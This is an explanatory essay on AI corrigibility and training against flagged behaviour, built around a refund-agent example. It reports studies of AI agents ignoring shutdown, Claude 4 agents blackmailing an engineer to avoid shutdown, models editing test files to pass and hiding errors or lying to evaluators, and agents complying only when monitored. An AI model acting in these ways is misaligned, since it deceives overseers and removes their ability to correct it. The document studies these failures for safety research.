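An agent that is wrong about its own objective may see no reason to accept correction. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a programming mistake reverses a sign in the robot's reward function one time in ten. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) In half of those cases, the robot ignores an instruction to shut down, because it doesn't know about the mistake, and causes a loss of 50 points. These losses average 2.5 points per game across all games, while the most that anyone can earn in a game is 2.

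When Carey hard-coded the robot to obey the shutdown instruction, the person could earn 0.9 points per game on average, but the losses returned if the robot could take a route that avoided the button. Rewarding the robot for shutting down didn't solve the problem. A large reward made it shut down even when it was working properly, and a reward that exactly compensated it for shutting down failed as soon as avoiding the button brought some small benefit. Carey argued for shutdown commands that depend only on one small, carefully checked module.

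*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) studies corrigible agents, which let people correct them or switch them off. It proves that no single reward can meet all five standard requirements for corrigibility across the problems it considers. It proposes separate objectives in strict order, with safety ranked above the task, so that no amount of task reward can outweigh a safety violation. A rule against late refunds ranked this way would prohibit them rather than merely penalise them.

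The off-switch game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the legacy or the modern kind. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

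| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the user does best by approving on version 2.0 and refusing on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The assistant therefore has a reason to bypass a perfectly rational user. If it could tell the user which kind of code it has, the user would approve only the two good combinations, and the average would rise to 2.

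This supports letting an agent attach facts to its request. "The parcel arrived on day 31" is more useful to a supervisor than "may I pay this refund?" But Garber and colleagues found that giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, can make the best strategy less deferential. They also assumed that asking carries no penalty. In the first example above, a 1-point penalty for each question would lower the acceptable error rate from 44% to 35%.

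Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also pointed out that if the robot can learn about the person's wishes elsewhere, it may prefer to disable the switch, find out more, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that an agent which treats its goal as settled will see human intervention only as interference. It also considers researcher Paul Christiano's more hopeful argument that rewarding deference in training may make it a stable habit. Such a habit may describe language models better than a calculation of Δ does, but it is unclear whether it would carry over to situations unlike those in training.

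### Learning when to ask

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game from one decision to many. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act alone ("play") or defer ("ask"), while the person chooses whether to let it proceed ("trust") or check it ("oversee"). The person can change the action only if the agent asks and the person oversees.

Under the main theorem, if the agent gains by switching from asking to acting alone at some step, the switch can't make the person worse off. This requires that one shared score captures how each side's choices affect that side's own results, and that the person doesn't benefit merely from being asked. Giving the agent and the person identical rewards is the simplest way to meet both conditions, but it makes the theorem close to a truism. Most of the difficulty is in writing a shared reward that reflects what the person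 wants.

The researchers tested the approach on 144 tool-use scenarios, such as giving guests access to a smart lock without a clear guest list. They trained on 114 and held back 30. At risky steps, the trained agent asked 99.4% of the time and the overseer checked 99.8% of the time. At safe steps, these rates fell to 3.9% and 2.7%. The overseer, which stood in for a human, was a second language model that learned alongside the agent. The researchers had also labelled the risky steps in advance and built the penalties around them. The experiment shows that two models can learn to coordinate, but not that human supervisors would respond the same way.

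After a rule change, an agent that learned under the old 60-day limit would still treat a refund on day 45 as safe and pay it without asking, so its supervisor would have no chance to step in. After each update, the shop would need to make the agent ask about every case the new rule affects until it has learned the new boundary.

### Restrictions and permissions

The cost of adopting a rule too early depends largely on whether it forbids something or allows something. Take two invented updates, each with a 90% chance of being right. The first is a restriction that saves the shop 100 a day if it is right and costs 200 a day if it is wrong. Adopting it at once is worth

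0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70 a day

A week's delay would therefore cost 490 on average. The shop can still check the restriction for mistakes while the agent follows it.

The second update is a permission that gains 20 a day if it is right and costs 500 a day if it is wrong:

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 500 = −32 a day

The shop would have to be more than 96% sure that this permission was right before adopting it untested. If a test costing 100 could reliably show whether it was right, the shop would adopt the permission only if it passed. Testing first would gain the shop 18 a day on average, so the test would pay for itself within six days.

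The shop could also limit the permission. If a spending cap cut the possible loss to 100 a day and the possible gain to 15, adopting the rule immediately would be worth 3.5 a day. The shop could start with the cap, have staff approve the first payments, and raise the cap as it gathered evidence.

These figures depend on the assumption that wrong permissions do more damage than wrong restrictions. That is often true of an agent that can spend money or delete data, because refusing usually leaves the choice open for later. But a ban on freezing suspicious accounts is a restriction, and it could cost a customer all their money in an afternoon. The instruction "Stop asking customers for identification" sounds like a restriction, but it permits payments that the agent used to block. The shop should classify each update by the most harmful action it makes possible. By this standard, the instruction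 that Grok could offend people, which went live untested, was a permission.

### Obeying now and training later

A refund limit works without training if the shop puts it in the agent's instructions or the refund tool, so the shop can wait before training the model on it. If the shop trains the model on a badly drafted limit right away, the agent may keep refusing refunds for late parcels even after someone corrects the text.

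The same caution applies to records the agent produces under a new rule. Suppose the shop discovers after three days that its limit should have counted from delivery. Tickets from those days contain refusals that followed the instructions but were wrong for the customers. If those tickets enter the training data with good ratings, the agent will learn the mistake. The shop should leave tickets decided under a new rule out of training until the rule has worked in some unusual cases and passed at least one review.

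In the longer term, training could also make the agent slower to accept the next rule change if it presents each rule as a permanent fact about what the shop wants. In the off-switch game, a robot that becomes surer of what people want has less reason to let them correct it, and in simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots became less obedient as they learned. No experiment described here tests whether this happens in language models. As a precaution, training examples could include rules that change, so that the model learns to follow the current limit instead of memorising 30 days.

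### What an enforcement layer adds

Delivering a rule promptly doesn't ensure that the agent follows it. Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* with a refund procedure for customers affected by a service outage. The agent had to open a ticket and offer a 30-day extension. If the customer declined, it had to offer a 50% credit. It could pay a refund of up to $500 only if the customer declined both offers.

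The researchers ran six language models five times in each of three setups. One gave the agent every tool in a single list, one divided the work among specialist agents, and the third used the researchers' own product, Skilder, which releases tools only after the agent has loaded the relevant role. In one scenario, the customer declined the extension and demanded a refund. The agents retrieved the policy in all 30 trials of every setup, but they recorded the required credit offer in only 20, 14 and 20 trials respectively.

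In the next scenario, the conversation continued to the point where a refund became valid. The researchers also added a guard to two of the setups, which blocked any refund until the agent had completed the earlier steps. These are the results out of 30 trials:

| Setup | Refund paid too early | Whole task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Single list of tools | 9 | 20 |
| Specialist agents | 18 | 9 |
| Skilder | 5 | 25 |
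| Single list with guard | 0 | 27 |
| Skilder with guard | 0 | 24 |

The guard stopped every early refund in both setups, but it didn't always help the agent finish the job. With Skilder, the guard blocked a refund in 12 trials, and the agent later completed a valid one in only eight of them. The single list with a guard did best overall, so the protection came from the guard, not from the product the researchers sell. They ran the test in a simulation with invented customer data, and 30 trials are too few to show a real difference between 24 completed tasks and 27.

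A guard also enforces only the condition written into it. In another test, a customer asked for a $1,200 refund when the agent's limit was $500, so the agent should have paid nothing and passed the case on. With the single list, which had no limit in the software, agents paid a refund in 54 of 60 trials. With Skilder, none paid more than $500, but in nine trials the agent broke the procedure by paying a partial refund of $500 that nobody had asked for.

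The shop therefore needs to change the refund tool as well as the agent's instructions. The tool should return a reason for each refusal so that the agent can select its next step.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to treat instructions from a company that deploys it much as an employee treats those of a fairly trusted employer. Claude should generally follow them without a stated reason, as long as a legitimate business could plausibly have one. It should scrutinize instructions that unlock behaviour more than instructions to be more careful. If a message is presented as coming from the company but is unverified, Claude should be wary of any extra freedom it grants, but can usually accept a request to be more cautious.

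The constitution allows Claude to voice disagreement and to refuse to take part in something it considers seriously wrong. But Claude should not lie, sabotage the work, or resist retraining or shutdown. Anthropic's reason, which is close to Carey's objection, is that training may have given the model mistaken values without anyone noticing, including the model, so people need to be able to correct it even when it is sure it is right. The constitution also covers cases like the change to Grok's prompt in May. If someone bypasses Anthropic's official processes for controlling Claude, Claude should withdraw its help and become passive, but it still should not resist shutdown.

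*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains how OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around faithfulness to human intent. The new version treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. "Ordinarily" allows for exceptions such as the parcel that arrived on day 31, where the literal rule and its purpose may differ. Versions from 2025 handled changes more mechanically, with a later instruction replacing an earlier one from the same level of authority. Under those versions, the model was supposed to point out possible mistakes in its instructions but respect the user's final decision, and it was not allowed to adopt goals of its own, such as evading shutdown.

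Both companies therefore want a model that can object openly and still accept correction. Anthropic puts more weight on the model's right to refuse, while OpenAI puts more on working out what the person meant. Neither approach lets the model verify where an update came from, so the software around it has to do that.

A model can also reject a genuine rule. In a simpler refund test by Stettler and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 dismissed the shop's policy as an attempt to manipulate it in three of ten trials with Skilder. In the trial they published, the model skipped the required offers, passed the refund to a billing manager, and told the customer that its internal instructions were unfair. The policy had reached the model as the result of a tool call, as text from strangers also does, and it required the offers even if the customer had already declined them. Putting the policy in the agent's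 standing instructions, with a sentence about its purpose, might have avoided the confusion.

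## Avoiding the flagged actions without avoiding the harm

An agent can accept every correction and still cause the harm that prompted the corrections. Suppose the shop discovers that the agent has been sending refunds to bank accounts that nobody had confirmed as the customer's. Supervisors see in the tickets that the agent paid each refund and then closed the ticket, so they start flagging that sequence. The agent soon switches to closing the ticket first and paying the refund afterwards, still without confirming the account.

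### What a penalty on flags can remove

Call a sequence of actions τ. Let F(τ) be 1 if supervisors flag the sequence and 0 if they don't, and let H(τ) be 1 if it causes the harm and 0 if it doesn't. V(τ) is the reward the sequence would earn without any flags. If each flag carries a penalty of λ, training pushes the agent towards the sequence with the highest

V(τ) − λF(τ)

H doesn't appear in this expression. Once λ is large enough, the best sequence is the most valuable one that supervisors don't flag. If they flag every harmful sequence and no others, this prevents the harm without blocking useful work. If they miss a harmful sequence that is worth more than every harmless one, the agent will choose it, however large λ is.

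The table shows how the agent's four options in the refund case score when a penalty of 15 applies to different things. Bold marks the best option in each column.

| Plan | Harmful? | No penalty | Penalty on "refund, then close" | Penalty on unconfirmed payouts | Penalty on every refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund, then close the ticket | Yes | **10** | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Close the ticket, then refund | Yes | 9 | **9** | −6 | −6 |
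| Confirm the account, then refund | No | 7 | 7 | **7** | −8 |
| No refund | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Penalising the flagged order leads to substitution, in which the agent switches to an unflagged plan that does the same harm. Flags fall to zero, so the penalty looks completely successful in the supervisors' records. Penalising unconfirmed payouts leads to repair, in which the agent confirms the account and still pays the customer. Penalising every refund leads to over-avoidance, which stops the harm but also stops the agent from doing its job.

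Raising the penalty on the flagged order can't make the agent avoid the harm. Once the penalty exceeds 1, the best plan is to close the ticket first, and it remains the best at any higher penalty because it never incurs one. If the penalty applies to unconfirmed payouts instead, a large enough one does change the agent's behavior. At 2 points the original plan still wins, by 8 to 7, and the agent starts confirming accounts only when the penalty exceeds 3.

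Training a model against one plan, unlike lowering one plan's score in a list of four, changes weights that also influence similar plans, so part of the penalty may carry over to them. If more than 13% of the 15 points carried over to closing first, and none to confirming the account, confirming would become the best plan even though supervisors had flagged only the original order. If more than 60% carried over to closing first and more than 47% to confirming, the agent would refuse everyone. The benefit may also be temporary, because an agent that occasionally closes first and earns 9 points will learn that this plan is still rewarded.

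### New habits in place of old ones

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained language models to write counselling replies and short stories. The reward came from a reward model, a program trained on people's preferences to score responses. With that score as the only reward, about 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The reward kept rising while scores on separate quality benchmarks rose and then fell.

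The researchers tried correcting the counselling reward model itself. They built about 15,000 pairs of responses in which the better one avoided the known bad habits, added them to the original 30,000 or so training examples, and retrained the reward model. When they trained the counselling model again with the corrected reward, its quality still rose and then fell, and it now exploited the reward mostly through different habits.

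Their main method, Dynalize, keeps adding flags during training. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses and can add one bad habit to a list. A second model checks every response against the list and subtracts half a point for each habit it finds. This is the reward-minus-flags formula above, with an F that keeps changing. It led to higher final benchmark scores than the reward alone, 3.80 instead of 3.37 for counselling and 60.5 instead of 54.8 for stories. Three of the researchers had helped create the counselling benchmark, but the story benchmark came from elsewhere.

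Even so, the penalties seem to have reduced only the specific habits on the list. Until the list included replies beginning with "Okay", they spread as fast as they had without penalties. Dynalize can also act only on habits already visible in the model's responses, so some substitution has to happen first.

### When the agent stops acting

Training with only a penalty is the easiest way to produce over-avoidance. In Li and Shi's *RLVP* (2026), a model that lost points for errors in mathematical proofs, but gained none for finishing a proof, stopped succeeding in each of three training runs. The simplest way to avoid errors was not to attempt the proof. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap.

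A badly chosen rule can have the same effect. In an airline customer-service test, the researchers penalised agents for breaking general rules of good practice, such as confirming before a risky tool call. Within a few rounds of training, the agents stopped making those calls. Rules drawn from the airline's own procedures, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, did not cause this problem. On average, though, agents trained with these rules did no better at the task than agents trained only on its outcome.

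The agent also has to discover the good alternative before training can strengthen it. Li and Shi built a task in which a model had to read an access file and request permission before changing a protected file. If it skipped either step, the change silently failed. The model never read the access file, even with the rule in its prompt, so every method that relied on rewards alone failed. Adding one demonstration to the training produced perfect results on new cases.

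The shop could run into this with its better-aimed penalty. If the agent has never confirmed an account, the choices it knows are worth −5, −6 and 0, so it will learn to refuse refunds. Before introducing the penalty, the shop should train the agent on some tickets in which an employee confirms the account and then pays.

### When penalties produce the intended behaviour

Penalties can work well when the flagged action is itself the harm. Li and Shi trained a small model to carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer, and penalised destructive commands such as deleting a database. Violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per task, while productive commands rose from about 4 to about 13, so the agent hadn't become passive. It completed only 10% of tasks with the penalty and 12% without it, so it is unclear how a more capable agent would respond.

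*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested penalties for cheating on a model that could solve its task honestly. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and a test file checked its answer. It could also edit both the problem and the test file, so it could pass without solving anything. Editing a file was the only way to cheat, and software can detect an edit exactly. An honest pass earned 1 point, and a pass by cheating earned 0.25 to 0.75 points less. Cheating fell below 20%, compared with a peak of over 90% without penalties, and the share of problems the model really solved recovered and kept improving. Strict instructions against tampering suppressed cheating faster, but the model then stopped solving problems altogether.

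The lesson also carried over to other programming tests, where a model could cheat in a different way, by writing the expected answers directly into its program instead of solving the general problem. Larger penalties in the original training reduced this kind of cheating from 38% to 15% of passing solutions on one benchmark and from 14% to 3% on another. This is evidence that a penalty can affect behaviour that was not itself penalised. The success on the first benchmark was only partial, because the model had cheated in just 3% of passing solutions before any of this training.

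The best result in the study came from removing examples of cheating, which made up about 1.2% of the worked examples the model had learned from before reinforcement learning. Cheating then stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the problems. The shop could likewise remove old tickets with unconfirmed payouts from its training examples.

Even an accurate flag needs a large enough penalty, because a detected shortcut can still score higher than an honest failure, as *hacktrace* (2026) points out. Its results varied with penalty size and training length. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) reports that training against a detector can make a model honest or lead it to conceal its dishonesty, depending on the training settings.

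### Training on the test or on the reasons

Anthropic's Claude 4 models, working as agents in fictional companies, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports what happened when Anthropic tried to train out this kind of misconduct. The experiments mainly used Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of tests for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

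The researchers first trained the model on situations close to the tests. Claude generated scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and the researchers kept only transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. Training on about 10,000 of these transcripts (30 million tokens) reduced misconduct only to 15%, although every transcript showed the right choice in a situation very similar to the tests.

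The researchers then regenerated the responses with added instructions to think carefully about ethics and be open about uncertainty. They deleted these instructions before training the model on the new responses, which explained the assistant's choice more fully. Misconduct fell to about 3%, and to about 1% when they increased the data to 85 million tokens.

Kutasov and colleagues found that training close to the test scenarios nearly eliminated misconduct on these tests but didn't reduce it in held-out automated audits, which look for many other kinds of bad behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. After such training, a low test score was like the shop's low flag count, a sign that the agent avoided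 the cases someone had checked.

A very different dataset did better. In its conversations, the user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how much automated defences should be able to do without human approval. The assistant explains the risks, suggests a tiered system, and says that the operations team and senior management should help decide. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations matched the result of the 85-million-token dataset on the original tests. The model trained on them also had the best overall misconduct score in an older version of the audit.

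The quality of the answers mattered more than the subject. In the last step of preparing this dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. Without that step, misconduct was 19%, nearly as high as before training. Skipping an earlier step, in which Claude improved the users' questions, raised misconduct only to 2%.

Anthropic also trained models on documents discussing the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written to target blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

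### How far the finding extends

These comparisons are good evidence about Claude Sonnet 4, because the researchers started from the same model and changed the training data. They are weaker evidence that reasons made the difference, because the advice conversations also differed from the test-like scenarios in subject and in who faced the dilemma, and rewriting an answer can improve its judgement as well as its explanation. Anthropic wrote the constitution, generated the data with its own models and designed the audits, so a mistaken idea of good behaviour could affect all three. However, it reported that its first fix failed. Kutasov and colleagues say that other companies may get different results, and they don't claim that their methods would stop a model from exploiting a faulty reward, as Composer did.

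In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) more carefully isolated the effect of explaining the reasons for rules. They wrote three rulebooks with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the reasons for them, and the third added detailed sub-rules until it was as long as the version with reasons. They trained Qwen models on documents about each rulebook and then on examples of good behaviour. Qwen2.5-32B misused its safety policies to justify harmful actions 20% of the time with only the rules, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and zero. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, but others can repeat the experiment because the models and code are public.

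Baines, Bostock and colleagues, researchers outside Anthropic, found that such training is fragile in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026). They taught a model about a fictional charter for assigning ships' crews fairly, then trained it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the pursuit of profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 2% of the training assignments with ones that favoured profit over the charter reduced this to 13%. In conversation, both versions endorsed the charter about equally often.

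Explaining a rule didn't make models follow it reliably. Baines and colleagues described two of the charter's rules in the documents but left them out of the later training examples. Learning about the charter raised compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The task was simple and the researchers ran most versions only once, but the result suggests a shop should demonstrate a rule as well as explain it.

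OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a more negative result. OpenAI trained a model on 230,000 documents in which AIs faced a choice and behaved well, but after further training in reasoning, the model showed no clear improvement on realistic chat and agent tests. This doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's findings, because the documents were fictional scenarios from another research group and OpenAI deliberately left out the safety training that Anthropic combines with its own documents.

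Reasons may not be necessary if the rewarded behaviour is broad enough. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded an OpenAI model for traits such as honesty and openness to correction in realistic conversations, without first training it on documents explaining the desired behaviour. It did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations than a model given the same amount of training without these conversations. Training only on health conversations also reduced deception and reward hacking elsewhere. This too is one company's study of its own model, but it suggests that narrow feedback is a large part of the problem, since penalising one order of two actions is much narrower than rewarding honesty in many situations.

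### Four remedies and their limits

The shop's most direct remedy is to penalise the outcome instead of flagging the order of the steps. Software can easily record whether the agent confirmed an account before paying, and a penalty on unconfirmed payouts covers both harmful plans. But often the company can't measure anything so close to the harm and has to wait for reports of actual losses. A penalty that rarely applies has little effect, as with late refunds that supervisors seldom catch. If one unconfirmed payout in 20 goes to a fraudster, the penalty for each loss would have to exceed 60 for the agent to confirm accounts. The reports might also arrive weeks after the payment, and losses that nobody discovers go unpenalised.

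Supervisors can also give a reason with each flag. "The money went to an account nobody had confirmed" still applies when the agent closed the ticket first, which a score of 1 out of 5 can't convey. Writing reasons takes supervisors' time, and the shop needs a way to use them, such as storing them in a skill or generating training examples from them. A wrong reason can make things worse. If the supervisor writes "you closed the ticket too early", the agent may learn to wait a day before closing it. Reasons also have to agree with the rest of the feedback. If some supervisors keep giving top marks for fast refunds to unconfirmed accounts, they could undo what the agent learned from the reasons, as a few conflicting examples did for Baines and colleagues. None of the experiments on reasons used supervisors' flags on a working agent, so the value of reasons in the shop is an inference.

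Before trusting a fix, the shop should test it on held-out cases. Like PolicyBank's sister tasks, some should change the details of the original mistake. For example, the agent might close the ticket first, split a refund into two payments, or send a gift card instead. Others should involve customers with confirmed accounts, to check that the agent still pays them. The tests should have the agent carry out the task, because a model can endorse a rule in conversation and still break it while doing the task.

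Testing like this takes many cases. If the agent still makes a harmful payment in 5% of cases, the shop needs 59 independent tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such payment. The tests will also miss any workaround that nobody thought to include. Once the shop has used a failed case to correct the agent, a later pass on that case doesn't show that the agent avoids the same harm in other cases, so the shop has to keep writing new ones.

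Finally, the shop can keep some measures out of training altogether. For example, it could trace a random sample of refunds each month and never use the results as rewards, notes or training examples. Baldo and colleagues needed separate benchmarks to recognise that their models were getting worse. The drawback is that the shop can't teach the agent directly from its most trustworthy information.

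Keeping a measure separate from training is also hard in practice. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for mistakenly applying training pressure to its models' written reasoning (the "chain of thought", or CoT), and warns that developers can make the same mistake with many other measures they meant to hold out. Training can also affect a measure indirectly. Baldo and colleagues' reward model scored only the finished stories, yet the share of the story-writing model's reasoning that named the online forum its prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%. The shop could cause a similar problem by repeatedly releasing whichever version of the agent did best in the monthly check, because that would select agents for their results on the check without training on it.

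## Feedback limited to what supervisors can see

Supervisors can rate only what they see. In the shop, a supervisor may be able to read a ticket but not the payment record. The shop may review complaints but never routine refunds, so those refunds get no feedback. A supervisor may also see the whole case and still misjudge it, because the agent's explanation is convincing or because the supervisor is tired after reviewing two hundred tickets that day. In all of these cases the agent can cause harm without being flagged, but more careful supervisors would help only with the misjudged tickets.

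### When part of the task is out of sight

Developers often show people two responses, ask which is better, and train the model towards what people prefer. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF teaches an agent when people see only part of what it did.

An evaluator who can't see everything has to guess the rest. Each run of the agent therefore has two values: G, which is what the run is really worth, and G_obs, which is what the evaluator expects it to be worth after seeing the visible part. With enough comparisons, training finds the behaviour with the highest average G_obs, whatever its G. The evaluator can be wrong in either direction:

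E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

E⁺ is the amount by which the evaluator overestimates a run, and E⁻ the amount by which the evaluator underestimates it.

Lang and colleagues compare the behaviour that training produces with the truly best behaviour. The trained behaviour shows *deceptive inflation* if evaluators overestimate it more, on average, than the best behaviour and also prefer it. It shows *overjustification* if evaluators underestimate it less, on average, but it is worth less. Neither definition requires intent. Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always look the same to the evaluator, a behaviour that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these faults when compared with a truly best behaviour that looks worse.

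Their main example is an agent that installs two pieces of software while the evaluator reads a log. The first installation works. The second succeeds half the time, and the agent can either log any error or suppress it. Suppose the outcomes have these values:

| Second installation | True value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | 11 | 11 |
| Fails, error in the log | −4 | −4 |
| Fails, error hidden | −5 | −2 |
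| Not attempted | 1 | −2 |

A hidden failure and an installation that the agent never attempted leave the same log. The evaluator thinks them equally likely, so it values both at −2, the average of −5 for the failure and 1 for no attempt. An agent that logs its errors is worth (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5, and the evaluator values it correctly. An agent that hides them is worth only (11 − 5)/2 = 3, but the evaluator values it at (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5. Training therefore favours hiding errors, which is deceptive inflation. Honest logging would look better only if the evaluator were more than 83% sure that such a log came from a hidden failure.

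But a suspicious evaluator can cause the opposite fault, called overjustification. Suppose the second installation has only a 10% chance of success, and the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The agent ought to stop after the first installation. Stopping is worth 1, but the evaluator rates it at −4.4. Attempting the second installation openly is worth −2.5, and the evaluator rates it correctly. The agent therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because that is the only way to show that it isn't hiding a failure. A refund agent could similarly ask every customer for documents it doesn't need, so that its tickets look thorough.

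When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on these examples, the agents nearly always switched behaviour where the theory predicted. The researchers also gave the learning algorithm a model of what the evaluator could see and would believe. This produced the best behaviour in three of four cases where ordinary training had not, although they attributed one of the three to luck. The method needs an accurate model of the evaluator's beliefs, which a company is unlikely to have for its supervisors. Even a perfect model may not be enough, because some differences in the agent's behaviour don't affect the feedback. It would be simpler for the shop to attach the payment provider's record to each ticket, so that the supervisor doesn't depend on the agent's account.

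### When supervisors misjudge what they see

Two studies from 2024 tested whether training on people's approval makes a model better at winning approval it doesn't deserve. Both used models that are small and old by current standards.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They then paid people to judge the models' outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which version they were judging. The table shows the share of wrong outputs that they accepted as correct.

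| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become lazier. But the model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed those tests. Its wrong answers to questions came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence.

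Later work has weakened this result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to roughly a tenth of that length before giving them to the model. The remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions, so the model couldn't learn to answer them correctly. The reward models didn't see the passage at all, so they could only reward answers for sounding right.

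Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model. They supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had stayed near 50% in the original study. They attribute the original problem entirely to the missing text, but one of their tests doesn't fully support this. When they cut the text again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the added reasoning therefore seems to have mattered too.

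They repeated only one of the three settings and none of the human judging. The programming result is the least affected, because the code truncated only about a third of the problems. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the programming effect. Wen and colleagues reply in the same post that truncating long inputs is common, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long documents. On that reading, the question-answering results apply more to a supervisor who rates the agent's explanation without opening the order record than to RLHF in general.

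Users also rate agents, and they often know less than a trained reviewer would about what the agent did. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on approval or disapproval from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the agent's booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give the agent lower ratings when it mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of booking. As in the example with the hidden log, the users' limited view caused this failure.

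In another setting, users could see everything relevant but still rewarded harmful responses. Simulated users told a therapy-style chatbot about harmful urges, such as wanting to use drugs, and some approved when it encouraged those urges. Even when only 2% of users approved, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their urges, while still giving everyone else proper advice. A supervisor who read 50 random conversations would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one of these users.

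Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having a second model discard harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the agent stopped lying about bookings and instead more often discouraged users from making them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change in the models that had learned to manipulate users.

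The study had no real users, so it can't show how many people give feedback like this. But Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has misled people in deployed systems. A well-known example is the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. (Micah Carroll worked on both the study of simulated users and the critique of Wen and colleagues.) Williams and colleagues argue that user feedback may cause more trouble than feedback from paid reviewers, because a model gets information about a user during the conversation but usually has none about the reviewer who will rate it later.

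### When feedback covers only monitored work

Suppose the shop's supervisors watch some tickets live, the agent can tell which ones, and the shop trains it only on those. One possible agent always applies the 30-day limit. Another applies it only when a supervisor is watching. If m = 1 means that a supervisor is watching and R is the reward, training increases

J = E[R | m = 1]

Nothing the agent does when m = 0 affects J. An agent that always complies and one that complies only when monitored act identically on the watched tickets, so they earn the same reward. Watching ten times as many tickets wouldn't separate them, because they would also get the same score on each new ticket. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Which agent the shop ends up with depends on what the model was like before training and on which behaviour is easier to learn.

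Random checks avoid this problem if the agent can't tell which tickets the shop will check, because then it can't behave well only on those. It may still decide a rare penalty is worth risking, as with the late refunds that supervisors seldom caught, but the misbehavior shows up in the scores.

Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, tested which behaviour training would favour in a model they had made susceptible. They started with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, and implanted four traits they think ordinary training could produce. The resulting model tries to maximise the total help it gives people over time, and values its own continued operation only for that purpose. It follows rules because of their consequences, and acts on what is likely instead of on the worst case. It also knows how oversight works. They trained it on about 11,300 synthetic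 documents and 718 example tasks, none of which showed a model behaving differently when nobody was watching.

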